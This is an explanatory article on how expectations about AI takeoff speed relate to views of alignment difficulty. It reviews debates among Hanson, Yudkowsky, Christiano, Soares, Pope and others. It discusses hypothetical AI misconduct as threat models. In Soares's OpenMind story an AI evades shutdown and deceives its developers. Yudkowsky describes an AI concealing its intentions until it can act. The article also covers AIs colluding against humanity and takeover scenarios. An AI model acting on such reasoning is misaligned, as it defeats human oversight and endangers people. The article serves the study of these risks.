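# Takeoff speed and disagreement over how hard AI alignment is

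## What the dispute is about and where it began

AI alignment is the work of giving an AI system aims that do not lead it to act against its developers or humanity. People who think advanced AI could be dangerous disagree widely about how hard this work will be. Some expect it to fail almost regardless of what anyone does, while others expect careful engineering to solve most of the problem. People in this debate also disagree about whether AI will pass human ability in a sudden jump or in steps, and the two disagreements are related.

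People who expect AI capabilities to jump suddenly tend to think alignment is very hard, while those who expect gradual progress tend to think it is tractable, meaning that a realistic amount of effort has a decent chance of success. The evidence for this pattern is what people have argued over the past two decades, not a survey, so it would be unwise to put a number on it. The forum wiki entry *AI Takeoff* credits the writers Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec with the view that a gradual transition would be safer and easier to engineer, and describes the rapid kind as "widely considered much more precarious". In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of a book by the pessimists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Clara Collier argues that their certainty of disaster is very hard to believe without "some radical discontinuity". Yudkowsky had told her that his arguments do not depend on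 a fast takeoff, but she disagreed. If she is right, the two beliefs tend to occur together because the pessimism depends on a jump; otherwise the pattern needs another explanation.

### The terms

Alignment concerns an AI's aims, which its behaviour may not reveal. An honest shop assistant and one who plans to steal once the owner goes on holiday behave the same while the owner is watching. Alignment difficulty is how much skill, time and luck it takes to align systems able to overpower humanity. A polite chatbot doesn't settle how hard that is, because it has no such power.

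Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it cannot do other mental work, such as designing a vaccine.

Takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI that far exceeds it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe its speed as how long that transition takes, though they also allow the endpoint to be a world in which AI does almost all the economically productive work.

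One possible cause of takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Takeoff could also happen without one, if human researchers found a far better design. Collier describes the strong version of an intelligence explosion, in which this feedback continues until a single AI outclasses all humans combined, as probably the most controversial premise among people who worry about superintelligence.

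### From Good to Bostrom

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first one would be the last invention that people need ever make. Discussions of AI seldom leave out this passage, as Gizmodo remarks, but they often drop Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

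That condition already contains the alignment problem. Good was not a pessimist, though. His essay opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. His argument also doesn't establish how long the explosion would take, so it could last an afternoon or a century.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated that gap on a shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden rise in ability.

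Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another. The company plans to keep its improvements to itself until it can burst out and more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood early that people could use computers to build better computer tools and ran a skilled team devoted to doing so. The team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 showed the public a computer mouse for the first time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a small group with a few big ideas does not get far ahead, because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

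Yudkowsky thought this comparison missed what would be new about AI. Natural selection built the human brain and the brain built science, but science has not yet redesigned the brain. An AI that understood its own design could improve its own ability to make improvements. He illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer's speed is constant, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. (In symbols, dx/dt = c gives x = ct when x starts at zero, while dx/dt = kx gives x = x₀eᵏᵗ from a starting distance x₀.) He expected an AI's progress to stay flat below some threshold of ability and to accelerate sharply, or go "foom", above it.

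Hanson found the growth mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that anyone can get runaway growth on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns and everything else. Usually, he said, dozens of factors change together, with several such loops among them, and growth is still exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

Hanson wrote that the main disagreement was over locality, meaning whether one project could pull far ahead of all the others. Speed was not the main issue, since Hanson himself thought history pointed to a transition lasting several years, sometime in the following century, after which the world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times faster. He distinguished an AI system's architecture (its few basic design choices) from its content (its many small modular features). If AIs improve mainly by adding content, and developers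 share standards and sell to one another, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any one project leaving the rest behind. Even if a project found twenty deep architectural insights that each doubled its system's power, the combined gain would be about a millionfold, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight, so a single project could produce a "foom", a sharp rise in an AI's intelligence. He thought the rise would probably be fast by human standards, but said that his core argument did not require it to happen within a week and that a foom lasting two years would matter just as much. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult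 but hardly unheard-of.

Alignment entered the debate through the disagreement over locality, or whether a single AI could grow powerful largely by its own efforts. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be arguing that such an AI would need little from anyone, so only its values would keep it from treating people as raw material, and that its behavior while weak would reveal little about its values once it was strong. Its builders would therefore have to get those values right in advance, with something close to proof. Yudkowsky did say that testing could not guarantee this and that a single mistake could be fatal. Hanson thought much less was needed in his own scenario, where many developers would be at roughly the same level. Each would have to show that it could pay for any harm its AI did, as he thought pit bull owners should, and developers and insurers who feared those costs would test for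 trouble and slow down where necessary.

Yudkowsky pointed out a weakness in that scenario. It is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of one another than to argue that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans. AIs with no built-in care for people could agree to cut people out. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. Neither man persuaded the other. In a later interview with AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, Hanson said that now was probably not the right time to work on reducing AI risk.

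Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw the technology very well. Hanson's favoured route to AI was copying human brains into computers, but Scott Alexander notes in the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning has since moved much faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky was for years highly skeptical of neural networks, the basis of today's systems, and has admitted the mistake, as Collier reports. These errors weaken both men's detailed predictions, but they matter less to the question of whether one project can get far ahead of the others, which also applies to neural networks.

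The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave takeoff speeds their familiar names in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, which gives people time to adapt and respond. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. It could happen without anyone noticing anything unusual before "the game is already lost", so humanity's fate would depend on preparations already in place.

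The names for takeoff speeds stuck, but the time ranges attached to them varied. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count days, weeks or months as fast and years or decades as slow. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, describes a slow takeoff as one in which abilities improve gradually over months or years. So a takeoff lasting six months is moderate for Bostrom, fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and slow in the textbook. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who took over Hanson's side of the argument, defined slow takeoff by the growth of world output instead. Two people who both expect a "slow takeoff" may therefore agree on little. The textbook separates speed from continuity, meaning whether abilities improve smoothly or in jumps, and much of the dispute over alignment depends on continuity.

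### Four positions

Views about takeoff and views about alignment combine in four main ways.

- A jump makes alignment hard. Bostrom's account of fast takeoff belongs here.
- Gradual progress makes alignment tractable. Collier is one holder of this view, and she attributes something close to it to most people now working on the problem.
- Alignment is hard at any speed. By his own account this is Yudkowsky's position, although critics such as Collier think his argument needs the jump.
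- Alignment is tractable at any speed. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard is an early and imperfect example. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes his 2006 objection that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Hibbard wasn't writing about takeoff, but his point, if it is sound, holds however quickly the AI got so clever.

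Someone who thinks alignment is hard if AI progress jumps, but tractable if it is gradual, will be pessimistic or optimistic about alignment depending on which takeoff they expect. A good enough forecast of AI progress would settle most of the argument about alignment for them, but very little of it for someone whose view of the difficulty doesn't depend on speed.

People's views also don't fit the list neatly. Alexander says Christiano holds "the gradualist torch" but reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

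### Why takeoff might matter to alignment

Takeoff speed could affect how hard alignment is by changing what researchers can learn from experience. If AI improves gradually, they can test systems slightly below human level and correct what goes wrong before the stakes become extreme. If it improves in a sudden jump, Alexander writes, they must have the theory of alignment ready beforehand, without any trial and error. The value of feedback from weaker systems depends on whether those systems resemble the dangerous ones, and on whether there will be a first critical try, a deployment in which an alignment failure could not be undone.

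Time matters separately from feedback, because some research takes months or years however many people work on it. A smooth takeoff that lasted only a few weeks would produce many intermediate systems, but researchers would have almost no chance to study them. If a sudden jump came after thirty uneventful years, they would have had decades to develop theory but no system close to the eventual one to test it on.

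Takeoff speed also matters for the institutions that would have to respond, such as governments, companies, courts and insurers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to handle a series of large problems much faster than its institutions can by default. A slower and more visible takeoff gives officials something to react to, though they might not react well. A gradual takeoff also has a drawback. Alexander points out that a sudden one would leave a single actor in control, who might be careful and could act without lobbying anyone, whereas a gradual one would spread control across competing firms and states, with many chances to influence the outcome but nobody in charge.

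## Gradual progress can still be fast

Someone who predicts a "slow takeoff" might mean that each AI system will be only modestly more capable than the last, that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence will take many years, or that no single project will get far ahead of the others. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false, and they have different consequences for alignment.

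Computer-generated faces improved quickly through small steps. In 2014 a technique called the generative adversarial network produced low-quality black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 it produced faces that could nearly pass for photographs. Each paper in between improved a little on the last and used more computing power, and the papers came out in quick succession.

Small steps can also leave one side far ahead. Rifles improved slightly each decade, but the European states that could manufacture them still had an enormous advantage over peoples who could not.

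### Christiano's output test

Under Christiano's 2018 definition, a takeoff is slow if world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In the fuller wording that AI Impacts quotes, Christiano also predicts an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. "Before" has to mean that the longer interval ends before the shorter one starts. Otherwise almost any growing economy would meet the definition, because output also doubles over any four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling.

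World output now doubles about every 25 years, as Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means it grows a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years would require about 19 percent a year, so even the "slow" phase would bring faster world growth than anyone alive has seen.

Suppose that successive doublings take 4 years, 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, each half as long as the one before. The four-year doubling ends at year 4 and the one-year doubling starts at year 6, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. But the whole series ends within eight years:

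4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 / (1 − ½) = 8

Output reaches twice its starting level at year 4, four times at year 6, eight times at year 7 and sixteen times six months after that. These points all lie on the curve Y = 8Y₀/(8 − t), where Y₀ is the starting output and t is the number of years. The curve is smooth until year 8, and the first doubling takes half that time. Real output can't become infinite, so growth would have to level off somewhere, but passing the test doesn't show where. Adding an eight-year doubling at the start, to fit the fuller wording, extends the total to 16 years but leaves the last eight unchanged.

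Christiano expected a slow takeoff to take years rather than decades. He thought that a slower takeoff meant faster progress beforehand, so that AI would have "a larger impact on the world, sooner". For example, if superintelligence arrives at year 8 by the smooth path, the economy is already eight times its original size at year 7. If it arrives by a jump, and output grows at 3 percent a year until then, the economy is only about 23 percent larger at year 7.

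Yudkowsky called that phrasing disingenuous in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on Christiano's essay and the conversation that followed. He objected that the comparison only works if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, and that date depends on what one believes about how AI improves. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to be further from today. On the graph he would draw, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own peak afterwards. Both comparisons are legitimate, since Christiano was describing the last years before superintelligence and Yudkowsky was asking how far away those years are.

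Another difficulty with the test is that it measures the economy, not AI. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on output until it was close to transforming everything. A reply beneath the post, evidently from Christiano, works out roughly where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies. In its example, human output is 1, AI can fully substitute for human work, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, taking total output from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only 1/81, so total output grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff just counts as slow.

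If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 0.5, and the total goes from 1.5 to 3 over that year. In the previous four years the economy has grown by only about half, or somewhat more if ordinary growth is included. This takeoff is fast by the test, although AI output followed a smooth exponential curve in both cases.

In the same reply, the writer said he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by the output test, from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Nearly all of that probability was close to the boundary. Over the same period, his probability of something like a true jump had kept falling, to below 10 percent on most definitions. These changes make sense together only if a fast takeoff is different from a discontinuous one.

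Yudkowsky gives another reason to expect output to be a poor guide to AI progress, which is that regulation and bureaucracy slow the use of new technology. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference to when anyone receives it. He mainly expected the economy to grow at about 5 percent a year until everybody suddenly died. If he is right, output would stay on trend whether or not AI was improving smoothly.

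### The same steps at three speeds

Measuring AI abilities directly avoids that problem. One common measure is the length of task a system can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. If a system can manage 16-hour tasks, it would take about seven doublings for its successors to manage 2,000-hour tasks, or about a year of full-time work (2,000 / 16 = 125, and log₂ 125 ≈ 7).

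METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, and others have estimated different doubling times from different stretches of the record. Seven doublings would take roughly 20 months at 89 days each, 28 months at 4 months each, and 49 months at 7 months each. These extrapolations are illustrative, since the trend could change at any point. A system that can do a year's work on its own is also not necessarily a superintelligence.

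All three paths are smooth and pass through the same intermediate levels of ability, but they differ in how long researchers have at each level. A team that needs six months to study a new system could finish before the next doubling on the slowest path, but on the quickest path it would be two doublings behind by the time it had results.

### Attempts to repair the vocabulary

One proposal is to replace "slow" with "continuous", to focus on whether any project breaks sharply with the earlier trend rather than on how long progress takes. CeSIA's textbook suggests thinking of continuity as a measure of surprise. This is helpful, although surprise depends partly on the forecaster. Someone who expected exponential growth and someone who expected linear growth could see the same curve and disagree about whether it jumped.

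Raemon (2024) objected bluntly to the term "slow takeoff" in the LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time. Raemon thinks the confusion arose because Christiano popularised the term and happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later one.

Raemon weakly expects smooth takeoffs to be faster than sharp ones on average, because in a smooth takeoff AI helps to develop more AI throughout, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. This explanation is a guess, but it shows how a "slow" takeoff could be the faster kind. Raemon worries most about policymakers, who are likely to take "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off.

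Raemon proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and objects to "continuous" only because people won't stick to a word with so many syllables. One commenter took "fast" to refer to the steepness of the curve, and so found even the post's title puzzling. "Soft" is also ambiguous, because some people use it to mean that progress is spread across many projects, which brings in the question of who leads. It is plainer to state the length, as in "a months-long takeoff" or "a years-long takeoff".

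### Smooth, and over in a few years

In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander stopped using the word "slow" after reading a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson predicted about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do them all. Alexander compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

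The best-known scenario of this kind is AI 2027, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms (2025) cites it against Collier's assumption that continuous progress leaves plenty of time. Harms writes that the forecasters extended what they took to be the predictable course of AI development. In their scenario, that trend leads without a break to an intelligence explosion within a few years, as AI systems improve themselves until people lose control.

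Collier had read AI 2027 in nearly the opposite way. She stressed that its several competing AIs grow more capable and more power-seeking over years, which gives people many chances to catch them. Harms agrees that these chances exist. In his reading, people lose control because they don't stop advancing AI before the last chance has passed, and the competition only makes stopping harder. Harms has the stronger argument about speed, since a chance to intervene helps only those who can act on it in time. AI 2027 is a story, so it can't show that events will go this way, but it does show that a person can consistently believe in both steady trends and a very short takeoff.

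The same team has since written AI 2040, a scenario with a much longer timeline. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. Economic growth still roughly doubles every year, so officials living through this slowdown might struggle to see it as one.

### Whether one project can pull ahead

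Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that gradual progress does not rule out a single winner, though it may seem to because rivals would always be close behind. He restated and corrected the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, the ability to disempower everyone else if one tries.

He assumed a soft takeoff resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could plausibly have conquered them during and after the Industrial Revolution. In a faster takeoff, the lead required should shrink proportionally, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Technology companies quite often have leads of that size, and an AI company might keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries. So he concluded that one project had a reasonable chance of getting a decisive advantage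 even without a jump.

His mistake was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 50 a year. The company is two years ahead. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rivals find 500 a year, and the same 100 ideas put the company only about ten weeks ahead. Kokotajlo compares the companies to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. The gap in seconds shrinks if most of their acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research helps every company.

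This weakens the argument considerably. Acceleration shrinks both the lead a project needs and the lead it has, so the front-runner gains little from faster progress unless it is producing much of that progress itself. Kokotajlo accepted that his original argument was wrong and that a widely distributed takeoff makes a decisive advantage less likely.

He still thought one was possible if the research was concentrated. He thought a company that did 30 percent of the strategically important work at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. The company wouldn't have to fight the US government, since it might take control of the government through lobbying and activism with AI's help. He doesn't derive the 30 percent figure, so it is best read as a judgement. The remaining claim is about how research is distributed, which the smoothness of the curve does not settle.

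Kokotajlo later described a world of one to five companies, each running a million copies of up to three of its smartest AIs. He told Rodriguez in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* that about ten minds would then decide almost everything. Most of humanity would have no say, even if no company had a clear lead over the others.

A smooth takeoff could still produce a single winner, but even a fast one doesn't guarantee it. Harms sees no reason why several AI systems couldn't take off in parallel, and Hanson had already imagined an entire industry growing explosively together.

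### Conclusions about alignment that no longer follow

AI progress could be continuous and still leave researchers little time, since they might have anywhere from four weeks to four years with the intermediate systems.

The distinction between gradual and slow progress matters when developers decide how soon to build powerful AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out an argument for building it sooner, which it associates with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The argument is that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some years now for a longer takeoff later. Altman usually says only "slow"; the paper adds "continuous" on the grounds that this strengthens the case and is probably what he means. But the trade depends on the takeoff being long. If a company hurries and gets a perfectly smooth takeoff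 that lasts eight months, it has given up years of preparation for very little.

Smooth progress also may not give a visible warning. Yudkowsky grants that before any AI can completely hide the meaning of its actions from its programmers, there will be one that can hide 95 percent of it, though perhaps only two hours earlier. That AI would expect to be caught, so it would do nothing suspicious. A small gain in ability can therefore produce a large change in behaviour. He assumes the AI already has hostile aims and understands its situation, which is much of what the optimists dispute, but his argument doesn't require a jump in ability.

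A takeoff with many leading projects isn't necessarily safe either, as Yudkowsky had already argued against Hanson. In a passage that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting until they could turn on humanity and succeed.

Pessimists make the opposite mistake if they infer from a short takeoff that earlier alignment work will be useless, because a takeoff could last a few months and still consist of small steps. The last safe system might then closely resemble the first dangerous one, and methods that worked on the safe system would have a fair chance of working on the dangerous one, if someone had developed them in time.

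## The case that a sudden jump makes alignment hard

People who expect AI abilities to jump think the first dangerous system will have little in common with the last safe one, so alignment methods that worked on the safe system may be of little use on the dangerous one. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), calls the jump a "sharp left turn" and argues that at some point an AI's abilities will extend far beyond its training, but its alignment won't extend with them.

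In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) remarks that a "hard takeoff", his term for a sudden and very fast one, is not necessarily bad, because the result depends on the AI's goals. Pessimists therefore have to argue both that AI ability is likely to jump and that developers would then fail to get the goals right.

### From chimpanzees to people

Humans quickly surpassed the other apes, though the human brain looks much like a chimpanzee's scaled up about four times. Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, with unremarkable results, whereas the next quadrupling brought mathematics, guns and spaceships. AI developers also keep enlarging their systems, and most enlargements might bring modest gains until one produces an AI that can take over the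 world.

The human step was also short, taking about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, or 1.4 percent. AI research began in the mid-1950s, and 1.4 percent of its history is about a year. Alexander calls this comparison forced, which is fair, because nothing ties the pace of AI research to the pace of evolution.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't optimizing for what humans later did with their intelligence. Doing science or designing machines does little for a chimpanzee's chances of leaving offspring, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both could go unselected. Alexander compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump suddenly, but only because management had neglected something obvious for years. AI developers want their systems to be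 useful, so they will probably make the easy improvements as they go.

Yudkowsky grants part of this. Since developers train AIs for generality, he expects generality to grow in a way that looks "at least somewhat different" from how it grew in apes. But he doesn't think this is a reason to expect a nearly general AI with a modest effect on the world to come first. Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but its argument moved even its own author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

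Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the sudden jump in human capabilities to culture. In other species, he argues, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Humans pass on some of what they learn. If a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of that learning survives in the culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Human progress could therefore leap while individual brains were improving smoothly. AI developers can't get a comparable jump by preserving learning that was previously lost, because they already spend most of their computing power on training one large model rather than millions of small ones that they then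 discard.

Yudkowsky considered a similar objection in 2013, that if humans have already crossed the threshold of sharing knowledge, AI can't gain as much by crossing it again. He answered that humans may have only just crossed it, since they can't copy a skill from one head to another or make a thousand copies of Einstein. But he acknowledged the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing. He admitted that growth records alone can hardly settle the question.

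A commenter on Pope's post objects that other animals do pass on learning. Some birds, for instance, teach their young to find food and avoid predators, so something else must explain why only human knowledge grew so rapidly. If it was a small innovation such as symbolic language, then a minor change would again have had enormous effects in the human case. Pope gives good reason not to predict AI's future from the history of apes, but he can't rule out a similar innovation in AI in the future.

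### A core of general reasoning

Yudkowsky thinks humans have some identifiable thing that chimpanzees lack, which would make the comparison with chimpanzees stronger. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and the same brains turned out to be able to build a nuclear plant, without our ancestors having to evolve a separate talent for metallurgy.

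Soares suggests that such different abilities might arrive together because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons have a simple logical structure, like the rules of arithmetic. A pupil who has learned long multiplication can multiply any two numbers, not just those in the times tables. Soares describes good reasoning as an "attractor well", meaning that systems with many different starting points end up there if training pushes them far enough. An AI that did so could master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats.

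The main argument against an all-or-nothing core is that generality seems to come in degrees. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so we should expect somebody to build a slightly worse general reasoner first. Yudkowsky answers with inventions that had no useful half-version, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the atomic bomb. But his remarks about minds fit Christiano's view better. In 2013 he preferred to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, rather than that humans have general intelligence, and he noted that many people never understand linear algebra. He later credited the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero with a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". A system can evidently be partly general. Its practical usefulness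 could still jump when the last missing part is added, but that is a weaker claim than that a system either has the core or lacks it.

### When AI research feeds on itself

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks how much more intelligent a mind becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. If each neutron produces an average of k new neutrons, N₀ neutrons become N₀kⁿ after n rounds, so the reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

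In Fermi's reactor, each round of fission produced 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the last (k = 1.0006). The number of neutrons therefore doubled roughly every 1,150 rounds, which took two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, and without them k would have been only 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth thus depends as much on how soon each return can be reinvested as on how large the return is.

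Yudkowsky then describes three possibilities for AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because returns diminish too quickly. For example, if performance is the base-10 logarithm of the work invested, a million units of work give a performance of 6, and reinvesting those 6 units raises it to less than 6.000003. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short, because an AI can rewrite its own code or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

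To argue for the explosion, he returns to human evolution, this time to estimate how much extra thinking is worth. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little to our ancestors, more efficient brain designs should have led to smaller brains, just as a household that already has enough light spends less on electricity when it gets better bulbs. Brains grew instead, which suggests that extra thinking was valuable.

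Genetics also limits how far the returns from improvements to the brain can have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3 percent advantage and half a million individuals, the chance is 6 percent and the time is 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06 percent and the time about 87,500 generations, or 1.75 million years at 20 years per generation. That is nearly the whole period since *Homo erectus* appeared. If each improvement had brought far less benefit than the one before, evolution would have nearly stopped.

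Evolution got these returns by blind trial and error, without the self-improvement that Yudkowsky had described to Hanson. He still expected a self-improving system to either stall or explode, and said that the range between the two need not be wide. Unlike Good, he doesn't think the system has to surpass humans at everything before it explodes. His median guess in 2013 was that an explosion would need significantly less than the AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running very fast and in parallel.

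Christiano disputes the claim about the narrow range. He says an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. The arithmetic of k partly supports this. While k is below 1, each unit of outside effort eventually yields 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) units in total. The total is double the original effort when k is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9 and a hundred times when it is 0.99. Researchers would probably notice AI multiplying their work tenfold before it could carry on without them. Fermi's team saw similar signs in their reactor. Each time they pulled the control rod out a little, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new height.

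Fermi saw those signs because he understood the reactor and went slowly. Yudkowsky worries about a team without that understanding and caution, such as one that gets excited by early results and runs the same AI on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. Then k might go from 0.5 to well above 1 in one step. The feedback argument therefore supports a jump only if k rises in large steps. If k rises gradually, the same feedback produces a continuous takeoff, though possibly a very fast one.

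Pope accepts that AIs could cause a fast takeoff by doing AI research or by gathering their own training data, but he expects either to be less abrupt than the human case. One commenter was less sure, pointing to AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games within days by playing against itself. The commenter argued that if somebody found a similarly open-ended way for language models to learn on their own, their ability might rise sharply in many fields at once. Another commenter replied with Christiano's point that this requires somebody to find a method that works really well before anyone finds one that works moderately well. How large such leaps tend to be is an empirical question that neither commenter could settle.

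### From a jump to failed alignment

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations to pursue objectives the staff describe in English. The AIs let certain characters remove them from a game, which is practice for accepting shutdown, and they stop strip-mining in Minecraft. They answer moral questions as well as any others. The staff decide that alignment was easy after all. Then one system begins to reason well about the wider world, and soon it avoids shutdown and deceives the staff when that helps.

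OpenMind tuned its methods on systems that could not have understood what they would lose by being shut down. Training gave those systems a habit of complying, but it didn't determine what a system would aim for once it understood the consequences. Soares again compares this with evolution. Hunger and sexual desire led our ancestors to eat and reproduce, which spread their genes. When humans became clever enough to understand genes, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex in order to spread their genes.

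Several safeguards could fail at once because they share a weakness. An AI can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running, so a capable reasoner has a motive to get around its training to accept shutdown, limit its effects and be honest. Soares argues that the "attractor well", the tendency of many kinds of training to produce good reasoning, does not repair these failures. It does not determine which goals the system reasons towards, and no equally strong tendency brings those goals in line with what people want.

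In Soares's story, the leap that exposes this failure also makes the AI able to threaten the whole world, so OpenMind has no chance to study the failure in a system too weak to do much harm and then try again. This is why pessimists say there will be only one try. A less careful rival might also reach the jump first. Yudkowsky thought a careful company might make its AI prove that each change to itself preserved the right aims. The AI would then need more ability before it could start improving itself.

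A commenter on Soares's post questioned whether the dangerous motives would arrive so early. Even if scientific reasoning and the coherent pursuit of goals rest on the same logic, an AI might become excellent at one long before the other. Similarly, matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, but someone who predicted before the Industrial Revolution that abundant energy would soon let people make matter in bulk would have been wrong, because the conversion takes far too much energy. If AI becomes superhuman at science well before it starts protecting its goals, developers will have a very capable and still manageable assistant in the meantime.

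Pope expects alignment methods to survive most jumps anyway. He lists eight methods, including training a model on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better use of training data and more efficient ways to train across many chips. He predicts that none of the advances will conflict catastrophically with any of the methods, even though the people behind the advances weren't trying to keep the methods working. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure. He also sees more risk in AIs that keep refining their own training data, because this feedback loop could carry them away from human values.

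This is a prediction, and Pope urges researchers to test it by trying out the pairs. His examples suggest that alignment methods can withstand ordinary engineering improvements. But the advances on his list mostly made models cheaper to train or somewhat better. Soares worries about an advance that gives a model both a reason to resist its developers and the means to do it, and none of those on the list did that.

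### How much of this needs a jump

Soares's central claim, that capabilities generalise further than alignment, does not imply a particular speed. An AI's reasoning could generalise further than its alignment gradually, over five years and twenty versions. The claim doesn't require self-improvement either. Soares means only that AI will become general enough to be dangerous, and humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

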